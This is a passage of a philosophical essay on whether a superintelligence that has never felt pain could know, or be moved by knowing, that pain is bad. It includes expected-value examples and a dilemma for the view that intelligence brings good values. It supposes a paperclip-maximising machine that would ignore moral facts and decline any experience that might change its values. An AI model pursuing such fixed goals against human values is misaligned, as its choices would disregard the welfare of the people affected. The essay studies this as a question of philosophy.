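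The example assumes that the experience would settle the question. Carlsmith's nihilist has felt plenty of pain and still denies that it is bad. A burn might also give the machine an aversion that it mistook for knowledge. Suppose that after the burn it would always conclude that pain is bad if this is true, but would also conclude this half the time if it is false. It would then get the 10 only half as often, so the expected value would be 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75, and the experience would be worth only 0.25. If a burn would convince the machine that pain is bad whether or not it is, the machine would always choose B afterwards. By its present estimate it would lose 4.5, so it should refuse the burn.

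The machine would also have no use for a burn if it could answer the question just as well by talking to the cook. The experience is worth 5 only if there is no easier way to get the same information.

The table is different for a machine that cares only about paperclips. If plan A produces a million paperclips and plan B produces none, these numbers are the same whether or not pain is bad. The machine will choose A, and nothing it could learn about how bad pain is would change its choice. It would not give up a single paperclip to have the experience. Ford's argument can therefore succeed for a machine that already wants to do what is best, but its builders have then given it the concern that the argument was supposed to explain.

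### A dilemma for the hope that intelligence brings good values

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the argument that some true beliefs would motivate any superintelligence assumes that more intelligent beings have more true beliefs. The knowledge argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because a superintelligence that has never suffered might not believe that pain is bad, or might believe it without the understanding needed to be motivated by it. People who hope that intelligence leads to good values therefore need to say whether a mind must feel pain to know that pain is bad.

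If knowing that pain is bad requires feeling, an unfeeling superintelligence lacks that knowledge, so the knowledge cannot lead it to act. However intelligent it is, it cannot gain the knowledge without acquiring feelings, and it has a reason to acquire them only if they would serve a goal it already has.

If feeling pain is not necessary for knowing that it is bad, the superintelligence can learn this from the cook or from a theory. The knowledge argument is then irrelevant, because it no longer matters that the machine has never suffered. Its behaviour will depend, as it would for a machine that had suffered a great deal, on whether moral judgements motivate by themselves and on how strong its other goals are.

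The dilemma remains even if there are two ways to know that pain is bad. On this view, the machine could know it from testimony, which need not motivate anyone, while people who have felt pain know it in a fuller way that does. An unfeeling machine would then have only the knowledge that need not motivate it, so it would be no more likely to care than if it had been ignorant. The fuller knowledge doesn't guarantee caring either, since the man who beats his son already has it.
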